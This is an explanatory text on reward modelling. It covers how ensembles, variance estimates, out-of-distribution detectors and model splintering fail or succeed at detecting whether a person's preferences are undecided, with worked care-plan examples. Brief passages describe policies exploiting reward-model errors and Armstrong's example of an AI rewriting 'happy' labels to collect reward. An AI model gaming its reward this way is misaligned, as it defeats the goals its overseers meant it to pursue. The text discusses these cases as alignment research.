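Asking individual annotators again is slow and expensive, so developers would like a signal they can compute without asking anyone. One option is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons and see where their predictions differ. Their disagreement reflects how much the training data leave undetermined about a person's preference, so it can be large when her preference is clear and close to zero when she has none.

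### How to build an ensemble

Training involves random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical data end up slightly different. Developers can give each member of the ensemble its own random seed, the number that determines these choices. They can also vary the data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, with equal probability, so each member learned from a different random half of the dataset.

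Reward models usually start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and training a full copy for each member of an ensemble takes a lot of computation. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, covers designs that need less computation because the members share most of their weights.

| Design | What differs between members | Members |
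|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | A small network that turns the language model's internal representation of a reply into a score | 20 |
| Separate adapters | A small set of extra weights added to the language model, and the final scoring layer | 8 |
| Dropout | Which parts of the representation are switched off at random during each prediction | 20 |
| Bayesian linear head | Nothing; a single scoring layer comes with an estimate of how uncertain its weights are | 1 |

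If K members give a reply the scores r₁ to r_K, with mean r̄, the usual measure of spread is their standard deviation:

u = √{[(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / (K − 1)}.

The spread of the members' scores can be large even when the members agree about every choice. Suppose three members score plan A at 1, 3 and 5, and plan B at 0, 2 and 4. The spread is 2 for each plan, but every member scores A exactly 1 higher than B. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the basic training method doesn't prevent one member from scoring everything higher than another. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training objective that pulls scores towards zero, and notes that developers often overlook this step. It is safer for a detector to measure the spread of r(A) − r(B), or of the members' choice probabilities.

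Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to a factual answer about who created Superman. Some of this variation may arise only because some models give higher scores to all answers. Any remaining variation most likely comes from unstable training, since few people would be torn about such an answer.

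### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Choice probabilities also allow a more informative measure. The entropy of a choice, in bits, measures how unpredictable it is. If p is the chance of choosing A, then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the choice is certain. Let p_k be the chance according to member k, and p̄ the average over all members. The entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

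H(p̄) = average of H(p_k) + disagreement.

The average of H(p_k) measures how random the members predict the labels to be. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain however much data the developer collected, while the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Variance can likewise be divided into variation within and between members, just as we divided the variation in patients' answers into variation within and between people.

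| Members' chances of choosing A | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

The top row could describe the patient whose weight on health ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. If she has chosen between the two care plans many times and picked each about half the time, every member will learn to predict 50 percent.

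The second row could describe a patient with a clear preference that the data never covered. Suppose that in all her recorded choices, the plan with better health also had more visits from a nurse. Two members fit these choices by rewarding health, and the other two by rewarding visits. When the hospital offers a plan with better health but fewer visits, the members disagree, although she cares only about health and could choose immediately. A detector that flags high disagreement would therefore flag this patient and miss the undecided one.

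Flagging high average entropy works better for these two patients, but it raises other false alarms. The top row also appears when a patient is indifferent, when half the annotators in a group firmly prefer one plan and half the other, and when all the members share the same ignorance. Suppose two replies differ only in a date, and none of the members can tell which date is correct. Annotators who know the date choose the right reply every time, but each member predicts 50 percent. The formula counts this as randomness in the labels, although a model that knew the date could predict them perfectly.

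### Why an ensemble is not a set of utilities

An ensemble resembles the set of utility functions that represents an incomplete preference, because each member is a scoring function. One could therefore apply the unanimity rule to the members. *RewardUQ* uses a similar rule. It puts an interval around each reply's average score, with a width proportional to the spread of the members' scores, and counts a prediction as confident only if the two replies' intervals do not overlap.

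However, the members are different explanations of the same answers, and they agree more as the number of answers grows. Suppose the undecided patient draws a new weight from her range each time she chooses. Members trained on resampled answers will typically put her chance of choosing A within about 0.05 of the rate in her answers after 100 choices between the care plans, and within about 0.005 after 10,000. If the hospital also collects her choices between many other plans, every member will settle on a weight near 0.5, even though her own range is still 0.4 to 0.6. If the hospital then raises plan A's health score by half a point, the members will unanimously rank A above B, although she still ranks neither above the other.

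For the same reason, a developer can't save time by running the small-improvement test on the models instead of on people. The models would give the same results as an indifferent person.

### Whether disagreement predicts error

Even as a measure of ignorance, disagreement has a mixed record. Gleave and Irving tested it on comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, using models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They repeatedly drew 16 random comparisons and selected the one on which the ensemble members' probabilities varied most, until they had 4,096 labels. Models trained on these comparisons were not significantly more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen ones. In an earlier study, a similar method had helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks.

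They also tried choosing the comparisons that a model predicted closest to 50 percent, which did no better. They attribute this to the labels being highly random in many of these comparisons, so that each new label improves the model little. If so, predictions near 50 percent identify comparisons with unpredictable answers, which is useful for finding undecided annotators even though it is a poor way to train a model.

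To test whether the disagreement itself was the problem, Gleave and Irving needed data with known correct probabilities. They trained one model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the correct probabilities, and generated new labels from them. This let them measure the exact error of an ensemble trained on those labels. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and rose to 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained about 13 percent of the variation in error.

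Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too alike because they all started from the same language model. If so, low disagreement is weak evidence that the data have settled a question, because the members may share assumptions inherited from that model. They suggest that thousands of members might be enough, or that developers could train several language models from scratch. More varied members would improve the estimate of what the models don't know, but they would still converge on 50 percent for the undecided patient.

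### Testing against recorded labels

*RewardUQ* tested newer and larger models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the RewardBench benchmark, where one reply in each pair is marked as better. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the separate heads on one training dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Designs that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The gains from increasing model size diminished, apparently because larger models were more overconfident.

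These results are about how well a method predicts the recorded labels, which the tests treat as the truth. To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* counts the predictions that match the label (T) and those that don't (F), and how many of each are confident (CT and CF). The score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

Suppose a model matches the label on 80 of 100 pairs. A confident match then adds 1/84 to its score, and a confident mismatch subtracts 1/36. Confidence raises the score on average only if the chance of matching the label is above 70 percent. If an annotator had no preference and picked a reply at random, the model scores higher on average by not being confident, which is what we want.

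A model gets the same credit for withholding confidence when annotators are undecided as when a pair has a clear answer that the model can't work out. It also loses credit for withholding confidence when undecided annotators share a habit, such as choosing the longer reply, because their labels are then predictable. A method could therefore rank first without being any better at telling whether people are undecided or the question is unfamiliar to the model.

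Calibration does not help with this either. A model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives the first reply a 70 percent chance of winning, that reply wins about 70 percent of the time. If it predicts 50 percent for 100 pairs and the first reply wins 50 of them, it is perfectly calibrated on those pairs, whether the annotators chose at random or had a firm preference in every pair that the model could not detect. *RewardUQ* found calibration errors below 0.1 for most methods, so their probabilities are reasonable forecasts of the labels but do not show why a label is hard to predict.

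### Image models and divided annotators

Few preference datasets have enough answers per comparison to test whether models are uncertain where people disagree, but some image datasets do. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested this on 10,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, each labelled by 51 people, and 3,572 pictures of faces, each labelled for expression by up to ten people. They trained eight models of three designs on other images from the same collections, and measured human disagreement by the entropy of the votes for each test image. The table shows how strongly the models' uncertainty correlated with human disagreement.

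| Measure | Animals and vehicles | Facial expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one model's prediction | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
| Average entropy of all eight models | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement between the eight models' labels | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The average entropy tracked human disagreement better than the disagreement between models did, though all the correlations were weak to moderate. We would expect this difference, since ambiguous images should make each model uncertain but need not make the models disagree. When Singh and Pakrashi kept only the images on which the models were at least 95 percent confident on average, average human disagreement fell by only about a quarter for animals and vehicles, and by just over a third for faces.

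The eight models gave the same label to 78 percent of the animal and vehicle pictures that divided people, compared with 93 percent of those on which people were unanimous. The first figure is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because a picture counted as dividing people if just one person out of 51 disagreed. If everyone had pressed the wrong key 1 percent of the time, about 40 percent of clear pictures would have counted. The faces provide better evidence that agreement between models can mislead. The models agreed on an expression in 1,195 cases where people did not, and in 103 of these the models' answer differed from the human majority's.

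The training labels probably explain part of the weak link. Each training image had a single label, with no record of how many people would have chosen another, so the labels gave the models little information about which images were ambiguous. Many reward models also learn from preference data with a single label per example. The study measured only disagreement between annotators, so it does not show how well a model's uncertainty tracks one person's indecision.

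### Models that predict a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context with a reward model that predicts a variance as well as a mean. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, combined a similar model with an ensemble. Each of their models predicts a mean and a standard deviation σ for several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. They use σ to estimate randomness in people's preferences, and the largest gap between the scores of three such models to estimate uncertainty in the models themselves. They count both differences between people and changes in one person's mood as randomness, so a high σ does not show which is present. They also acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty are usually hard to tell apart, and recommend discarding scores with high uncertainty of either kind. This is a sensible precaution in training, but it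 may remove the decisions that a detector is meant to find.

The way they trained the model also affects what σ means. In the version that did best on RewardBench, the model draws a random score from its predicted distribution, and training reduces the squared difference between this score and the annotators' rating R. On average, the squared difference is

(μ − R)² + σ².

Training can always reduce this by making σ smaller, however much the ratings vary, so the σ in this version is a doubtful measure of how much people's preferences vary. Another version fits μ and σ to make the actual ratings as probable as possible, which rewards a σ that matches their spread. It scored slightly lower on the benchmark (91.7 against 92.9).

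With comparisons instead of ratings, there is a further difficulty. Suppose the value of each reply follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance that an annotator chooses A is then

P(A chosen over B) = Φ[(r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)],

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the chance is 76 percent. It is also 76 percent if we double all the means and standard deviations. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that this holds for every comparison in a dataset, so comparisons alone can't fix the scale of the means and variances. A rule such as "flag any reply with a standard deviation above 2" would therefore be meaningless, because another model could make identical predictions with every standard deviation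 half as large.

Their solution is to add two questions about individual replies, for example whether a reply is at least acceptable and whether it is good. These questions act as anchors at two fixed points, t₁ and t₂, on the scale of value. If a reply passes them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the numbers for which Φ gives those probabilities, then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s × z₁.

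Suppose the anchors are at −1 and 1, and a reply is acceptable 84 percent of the time and good 50 percent of the time. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so s is about 2 and r is about 1. A reply that is acceptable 98 percent of the time and good 50 percent of the time has the same mean but about half the standard deviation.

In the main experiments, the anchor labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges. Anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73 percent to between 78 and 82 percent for models trained on one version of MultiPref. Part of this gain could come from the other models' judgments of quality, which were not used to train the version without anchors. The anchors also weakened the correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations, which suggests that the two carry more separate information. But a judge that gives each reply one fixed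 score puts it on one side of each anchor, so these labels don't directly record how people's opinions of the reply vary.

Anchor labels from people would improve this, but a large variance would still have several explanations. When the variance is large, small improvements have little effect on choices. An advantage of 0.25 in A's mean raises the chance of choosing A from 50 to 96 percent if both standard deviations are 0.1, but only to 57 percent if both are 1. An undecided person may respond this weakly, but so may an indifferent person whose answers are noisy.

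### Agreement on random labels

Members of an ensemble can also agree because they share a tendency unrelated to anyone's preferences. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after swapping the chosen and rejected replies in a random share of them. When that share is 50 percent, the labels contain no information about which reply anyone preferred. Models trained on these labels did no better than chance on new pairs, but they still tended to give longer replies higher scores.

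Wu reports a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score for the random labels, and an ordinary correlation of 0.16 for the original labels. These are different measures, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The ordinary correlation rose to 0.29 when 30 percent of the labels were swapped, but was only 0.15 at 50 percent. It is therefore unclear whether random labels make models rely more on length, but they do not stop models from relying on it.

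Wu trained each type of model with three or five different seeds but does not report how often these models ranked the same pair the same way. If they all favoured longer replies, an ensemble of them would often agree on which of two replies is better, even though the labels reflect no preference. The ensemble's probabilities would be less misleading than its agreement, because each member would put most choices near 50 percent. With half the labels swapped, the differences between scores clustered around zero and almost none of the correct predictions were confident.

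The harm comes from systems that use only the ranking. Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used the random-label model to select the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. A model trained on the original labels rated the selected replies no higher than randomly chosen ones. The random-label model's own scores for its selections still rose as it had more replies to choose from, because the highest score in a larger set tends to be higher.

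Real datasets contain a smaller share of arbitrary labels, which are hard to detect from accuracy. Swapping 10 percent of the labels is equivalent to replacing 20 percent with coin tosses, since half of the tosses would match the original label, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in score between the chosen and rejected replies is more sensitive. For the smaller type of model, it halved when 16 percent of the labels were swapped, equivalent to about a third being coin tosses. For the larger type, it halved at 33 percent, equivalent to about two thirds. But a developer would need a model trained on clean labels to know how large the difference should be.

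### Collecting labels where members disagree

Disagreement is more useful for deciding what to ask than for deciding whether a preference exists. When the ensemble's members disagree about a choice, which can happen on any input unlike the training data, the developer can ask the person about that choice and similar ones, then retrain the members. For the patient whose recorded plans always combined better health with more nurse visits, a few comparisons that vary health and nurse visits separately should bring all the members close to 95 percent.

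If the reward models instead converge on 50 percent, her answers are split, and the developer can offer her a slightly improved version of one option. All the new labels should come from her, not from a pool of annotators.

The developer should also repeat some choices on which every member is confident, but present the options differently. The members can all be confident just because the person has a habit, such as taking whichever plan the doctor mentions first.

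## Distance from the preference data

A developer can also check, without asking anyone, whether a choice is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in the training data. A reward model's scores are less reliable for such choices, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested detecting them and deferring to a person. But a person may find an out-of-distribution choice easy, and her preferences may not settle one that resembles the training data.

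### How to measure distance

Before a reward model scores a reply, it turns the prompt and reply into a list of numbers, its internal representation z. The developer calculates the average μ of these representations over the training data, and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new reply is

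d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

and the detector flags the reply if d² is above a threshold.

This distance is large for unusual combinations of features, even if each feature is ordinary on its own. Suppose again that the recorded care plans with better health usually had more nurse visits, and that these are the only two features, with a correlation of 0.9. A plan one standard deviation above average on both has a d² of about 1. A plan one standard deviation above average on health and one below on visits has a d² of 20. If the features follow a normal distribution, only about one plan in 22,000 would have a larger d². The detector flags the second plan even if the patient cares only about health.

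The formula uses the plans the patient saw but not her choices between them. If she had chosen by coin toss every time, d² would be the same, as long as the representation did not change. Training on her answers can change the representation, but the distance measures only how well the data cover the new plan.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive a similar measure from the last layer of a reward model. If e is the representation there, their uncertainty is

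U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M is the sum of e eᵀ over all chosen and rejected replies in the data, plus λ times the identity matrix, and b sets the scale. Under strong assumptions, including an infinitely wide network, U plus a constant limits how far the estimated reward can be from the true one. With a single feature, and λ and e both equal to 1, U is 0.1b after 99 replies and 0.01b after 9,999. It therefore approaches zero for a choice that an undecided patient has faced thousands of times. The derivation assumes that a true reward exists, as *RewardUQ* also does, so a high U can only mean that the developer does not know it.

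### Density, neighbours and energy

The Mahalanobis distance works best when the training data form one cluster. Suppose half of the training replies lie near −5 on some feature and half near 5. A reply at 0 is at the mean, so its d² is zero, but nothing in the data resembles it. A nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to the closest training examples, would be about 5 and could flag the reply. A density model fitted to both clusters could also flag it, because training examples are rare near 0.

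Developers do not always release a reward model's training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, therefore use an energy score, which needs only the model's rewards for the two replies:

E = −ln[exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

A high energy is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input. The score comes from image classifiers, whose outputs rise as an image looks more like the training examples of a class. A reward model's outputs rise with the quality of the reply, so familiar replies can have a high energy just because they are poor. Two familiar but poor replies with rewards of −3 have an energy of 2.3, while two unfamiliar but good replies with rewards of 3 have an energy of −3.7. Adding the same number to every reward also changes the energy without changing any predicted choice.

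| Score | What it flags | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Replies far from the average, given the usual variation | The data form several clusters |
| Density | Replies in regions where training examples are rare | The density model fits poorly, or a change of scale stretches some regions more than others |
| Nearest neighbour | Replies far from even the closest examples | Irrelevant features dominate the distance |
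| Energy | Pairs in which both rewards are low | The replies are familiar but bad |

### Tests on preference data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested a variant of the Mahalanobis distance on prompts. The researchers fitted it to prompts from people who wanted help, then tried to pick out prompts from people who were trying to provoke harmful replies. The best version gave the harmful prompt a higher score than the helpful one in about 85 percent of random pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Given ten harmful examples, the detector reached 94 percent.

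The variant subtracts the distance we would get by treating the features as uncorrelated, so it mainly measures how unusual the combination of features is. In the nurse example, the plan with better health but fewer visits scores 20 − 2 = 18. A plan five standard deviations above average on both features scores about −24, below the zero that an average plan scores, so the detector could miss an extreme case that fits the usual pattern.

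LeVine and colleagues tested the energy score on a reward model trained on English summaries. They translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column of the table below shows how often a translated example got a higher energy than an English one.

| What they translated | Accuracy of the reward model | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | – |
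| Original texts | 70.3% | 63% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 73% |
| Both | 64.4% | 77% |

The energy score gives some warning that the model has become less accurate. But someone who reads French well would probably rank the French summaries much as an English reader ranks the originals, unless the translation introduced errors. The drop in accuracy reflects the model's limitations and is no reason to think readers became undecided.

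In another test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. The more they garbled the text, the easier it was to detect, but they acknowledge that the original ranking may no longer hold for heavily garbled summaries. A reader may well be indifferent between two such summaries because neither is useful.

The most useful evidence comes from a different experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did significantly worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. If the annotators had picked at random, every model would have been right about half the time. So the annotators' choices followed a pattern, and models that hadn't been trained on that kind of comparison predicted the opposite choice more often than not.

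Developers also use distance to look for replies that exploit a reward model's errors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far replies are from those the language model gave before reinforcement learning. A reply that earns a high reward by exploiting an error may be far from anything in the preference data, but a person may easily reject it.

### Unfamiliar or undecided

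Novelty and indeterminacy can occur separately or together, as four decisions facing the patient whose weight on health ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 show.

| | Her preferences settle it | Her preferences do not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Plan A or plan C, which is worse at every weight in her range | Plan A or plan B; for someone else, a career in law or in music |
| Unfamiliar | Plan A with or without a new device that adds no benefit and causes a kind of burn nobody has seen before | An implant that would save her memory but change her personality |

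The new device is easy to reject. If the burn lowers the value of plan A by k, the plan is worth 3 + 5w without the device and 3 + 5w − k with it. The data contain no information about k, but as long as k is above zero, the patient prefers the plan without the device for every weight w.

A perfect novelty detector would flag both unfamiliar decisions (the bottom row), but the hospital needs to find the indeterminate ones (the right-hand column). Unfamiliar decisions may be indeterminate more often, since people have had less reason to work out what they want. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are unfamiliar, and 30 percent of these are indeterminate, compared with 5 percent of the 900 familiar ones. The detector would then find 30 of the 75 indeterminate decisions and raise 70 false alarms.

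A decision can also be unfamiliar to the model but not to the person. A patient who has lived with a rare disease for thirty years may know exactly what she would give up for another year of independence, even if the data include nobody like her. Conversely, the choice between plans A and B may be common in the hospital's records but new to someone who has just received a diagnosis.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that its method identifies both inconsistent labels and out-of-distribution inputs better than competing methods. Detecting inconsistent labels is closer to what the hospital needs, but labels can be inconsistent for reasons other than a person being undecided.

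### What the representation leaves out

A distance also depends on what the model has learned to represent. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The distance was larger for a dog than for a familiar image only 54 percent of the time. The classifier had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented them in similar ways. Similarly, a reward model that had not been trained to distinguish saving a patient's memory from preserving her personality might place the implant close to ordinary treatments.

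Extra features also cause problems. Li and colleagues improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the features that best separated the familiar images from a particular set of unfamiliar ones. But the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect, so a developer who doesn't know which kind to expect cannot choose the right features in advance.

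Other detectors flag inputs that a classifier labels with low confidence. Li and colleagues tested these on familiar photographs that showed several objects and so had several correct labels. The detectors ranked an unfamiliar image as less familiar than one of these photographs only about 60 percent of the time. They also missed many unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labelled with high confidence. For a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar examples also accepted more than 90 percent of examples from two other datasets.

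Ensembles do not avoid these problems. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement between reward models as a sign of novelty. But in *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found more disagreement on replies closer to the training data, though they compared only three settings.

The developer must also choose whether to score individual options or comparisons between them. Law and music may each appear thousands of times in the data without anyone having chosen between them. A detector that scores each option separately will classify both as familiar. To detect that the comparison is new, the developer would have to measure how far the difference between the two representations, z(A) − z(B), is from the differences in past comparisons.

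### Limits on any novelty detector

Li and colleagues show with an example why even an accurate model of the training data may not detect novelty well. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule treats higher values as more unusual, and it ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one 92 percent of the time. A rule that flags inputs with a low density under the familiar distribution does so only 86 percent of the time, because it also flags very low values, which rarely come from unfamiliar inputs. A developer would need to know what the unfamiliar inputs look like to find the better rule.

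Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examine whether a detector can learn to find all kinds of novelty from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance for every distribution under consideration. They prove that detection is unlearnable in several settings. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they show that overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can make detection unlearnable. Even without overlap, detectors based on standard fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations.

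Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call earlier negative results on OOD detection highly pessimistic and note that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every distribution, from non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard where the amount can depend on the distribution. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability.

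The criticisms are therefore strongest against a detector meant to catch any kind of novelty. The large improvement from ten harmful prompts suggests that a developer who knows what to look for can do much better. But even a better detector would flag the new device that causes burns and miss the choice between law and music.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong's idea of model splintering is more relevant to indeterminate preferences, because it concerns what a person's past judgments imply about a new case. A model splinters when the features or concepts someone based a goal on break down, for example because features that had always occurred together start to occur separately.

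In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of an AI system that learns from pictures of people. Every picture of a smiling person has "happy" written on it, and every other picture has "sad". The system gets a reward for the happy pictures. It then gains the ability to change the text, so it can write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling.

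Let S be 1 if the person is smiling and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 if the text is "happy" and 0 if it is "sad". In the training pictures S always equals T, so they fit every reward of the form

R = αS + (1 − α)T,

whatever the value of α. The candidates differ only on the new pictures.

| Picture | Only the smile counts (α = 1) | Only the text counts (α = 0) | Both count equally (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
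| Smiling, "happy" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not smiling, "sad" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smiling, "sad" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Not smiling, "happy" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The number of possible extensions grows quickly with the number of features. If two yes-or-no features have always occurred together, two combinations are new, and there are four ways to label the pair as good or bad. With three features there are 64 ways, and with four there are 16,384. If every extension counted, any new case would splinter the reward, so Armstrong counts only those that are simple and fit the original reward closely. He adds in the AXRP interview that new data can show which features to separate, even without labels. If a system has learned from pictures of two zeros or two ones, stacked vertically, every curve of every digit is a possible feature. Once it is given a picture of a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between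 the top digit and the bottom digit.

### Armstrong's remedies and some objections

Armstrong mainly proposes that the system generate several candidate rewards and ask a person about the cases where the candidates differ. One question about a smiling person labelled "sad" would help a great deal here. If the system can't ask, it should act more cautiously the more the candidates diverge. For example, it could judge each picture by the lowest reward any candidate gives it, and so aim for smiling people labelled "happy".

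He also suggests that a system should try to preserve whatever accompanied good outcomes in its training data. An AI system that learns from records of successful cancer treatment would try not only to remove its patients' tumours but also to keep them alive longer. But surviving patients also complain of pain and pay more taxes, so someone would have to tell the system which of these features it need not preserve.

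In the discussion of Armstrong's proposal, one reader objected that he had combined two problems, new kinds of input and changes that a system makes to its own model. The reader would use "splintering" mainly for the second. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may learn to go by colour, and will then misclassify a white cat. This is an example of the first problem, because the animals have changed but the classifier's features have not. The distinction affects prevention, since a developer could monitor the environment for new kinds of input but would have to restrict the system's design to avoid dangerous changes to its model. Armstrong replied that lessons from one problem may apply to the other. The reader also warned that no measure of uncertainty is guaranteed to catch every bad situation, and Armstrong agreed that detection is a matter of degree.

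Another reader suggested that people feel surprised and confused when they have to revise their model of the world, and torn when their goals splinter. This roughly matches the distinction between novelty and indeterminacy. A device that causes a new kind of burn might surprise the patient without making them feel at all torn about refusing it. Someone choosing between law and music could feel torn even if neither option surprises them.

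### Whose gap it is

A system's data can allow rival extensions even when the person's preference is determinate. Whoever labelled the pictures probably cared about the smile, or the happiness behind it, and could say so immediately, but the system's data doesn't include that answer. Armstrong similarly distinguishes preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail from preferences that are underdefined. More feedback can settle what people meant in the first case, but in the second the system also needs some way to resolve the ambiguity.

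The implant may be a case of the second kind. Suppose the patient has always wanted to remain herself and has never faced a choice that traded her memory against her personality. If M measures how much of her memory survives and P how much of her personality does, her past choices fit αM + (1 − α)P for any α. The hospital doesn't know which α is hers, and she may not know either, because she has never had to decide. The hospital could ask her about an implant that saves slightly more of her memory. If she still ranks neither option above the other, and the hospital can rule out noise and thresholds, the gap is probably in her preferences as well as in the hospital's knowledge.

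A single extension doesn't show that a preference is settled either. Only a weight near 0.5 fits the undecided patient's answers well once there are enough of them, and the members of an ensemble converge on it. A detector that looks for splintering would therefore fail to flag her choice between plans A and B, and probably the choice between law and music.

Asking people about a new case can also change what they want. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension of a moral idea, although it seems to contradict what its writers intended. Many people who accepted the phrase when it was written would have rejected votes for women, and later agreement does not prove that their values had already settled the question.

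## AI models that can report that no preference exists

Disagreement among reward models and distance from the training data are indirect signs of indeterminacy, because these models are built on the assumption that everyone has a complete ranking. A developer could drop this assumption by letting people answer "cannot compare" and training a model that can give the same answer.

### Learning a range of weights

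Suppose the hospital asks a patient about several versions of the two care plans and lets her answer "cannot compare". Each pair has a break-even weight on health, at which the plans are equally good. If she prefers the plan that is better for health, her whole range of weights lies at or above the break-even weight. If she prefers the other plan, her whole range lies at or below it. If she cannot compare them, her range extends to both sides.

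| Pair | Break-even weight | Her answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A or plan B | 0.50 | Cannot compare | Her range extends to both sides of 0.50 |
| A with a health score of 9.5, or B | 0.42 | Cannot compare | Her range starts below 0.42 |
| A with a health score of 10, or B | 0.40 | A | It starts at 0.40 or above |
| A, or B with an autonomy score of 8.5 | 0.58 | Cannot compare | It ends above 0.58 |
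| A, or B with an autonomy score of 9 | 0.60 | B | It ends at 0.60 or below |

Five answers are enough to locate the ends of her range to within about 0.02. With forced choices, more data would only have moved the model closer to a single weight of 0.5.

The model can then compare any two plans at every weight in the range and return one of four verdicts. It needs a small margin, here 0.1 points, because fitted values are almost never exactly equal.

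| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| A | At some weights A is ahead by more than the margin, and at none is B |
| B | At some weights B is ahead by more than the margin, and at none is A |
| Equal | The plans are within the margin of each other at every weight |
| Not comparable | A is ahead by more than the margin at some weights, and B at others |

The verdict on plans A and B is "not comparable" for this patient, "equal" for someone with a weight of exactly 0.5, and "A" for someone with a weight of 0.7. The model may also lack the information to determine which verdict is right. If the break-even weight for a new pair is 0.41, the five answers do not show whether her range extends that far, so the model should ask her.

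*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a more general learner that doesn't need named features such as health and autonomy. It looks for two unknown utility functions. If a person keeps only one of two options, both functions must rank it higher, and if she keeps both, the functions must rank them in opposite orders. In the paper's example, the two functions give one option 9.47 and 3.05 and another 9.1 and 8.88, so the person keeps both. The learner represents its uncertainty about each function separately from the person's lack of a preference between options. From 100 simulated choices among 60 options, it recovered functions that ranked the options much as the originals did.

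This test was easier than learning from real people. The simulated person followed the rule exactly, and the learner knew in advance that there were two functions. The method assumes that no two options have exactly the same utility, so it cannot report that options are equal unless a developer adds a margin. It also treats every "cannot compare" as a conflict between utilities, although people also opt out because they want more information or dislike the decision.

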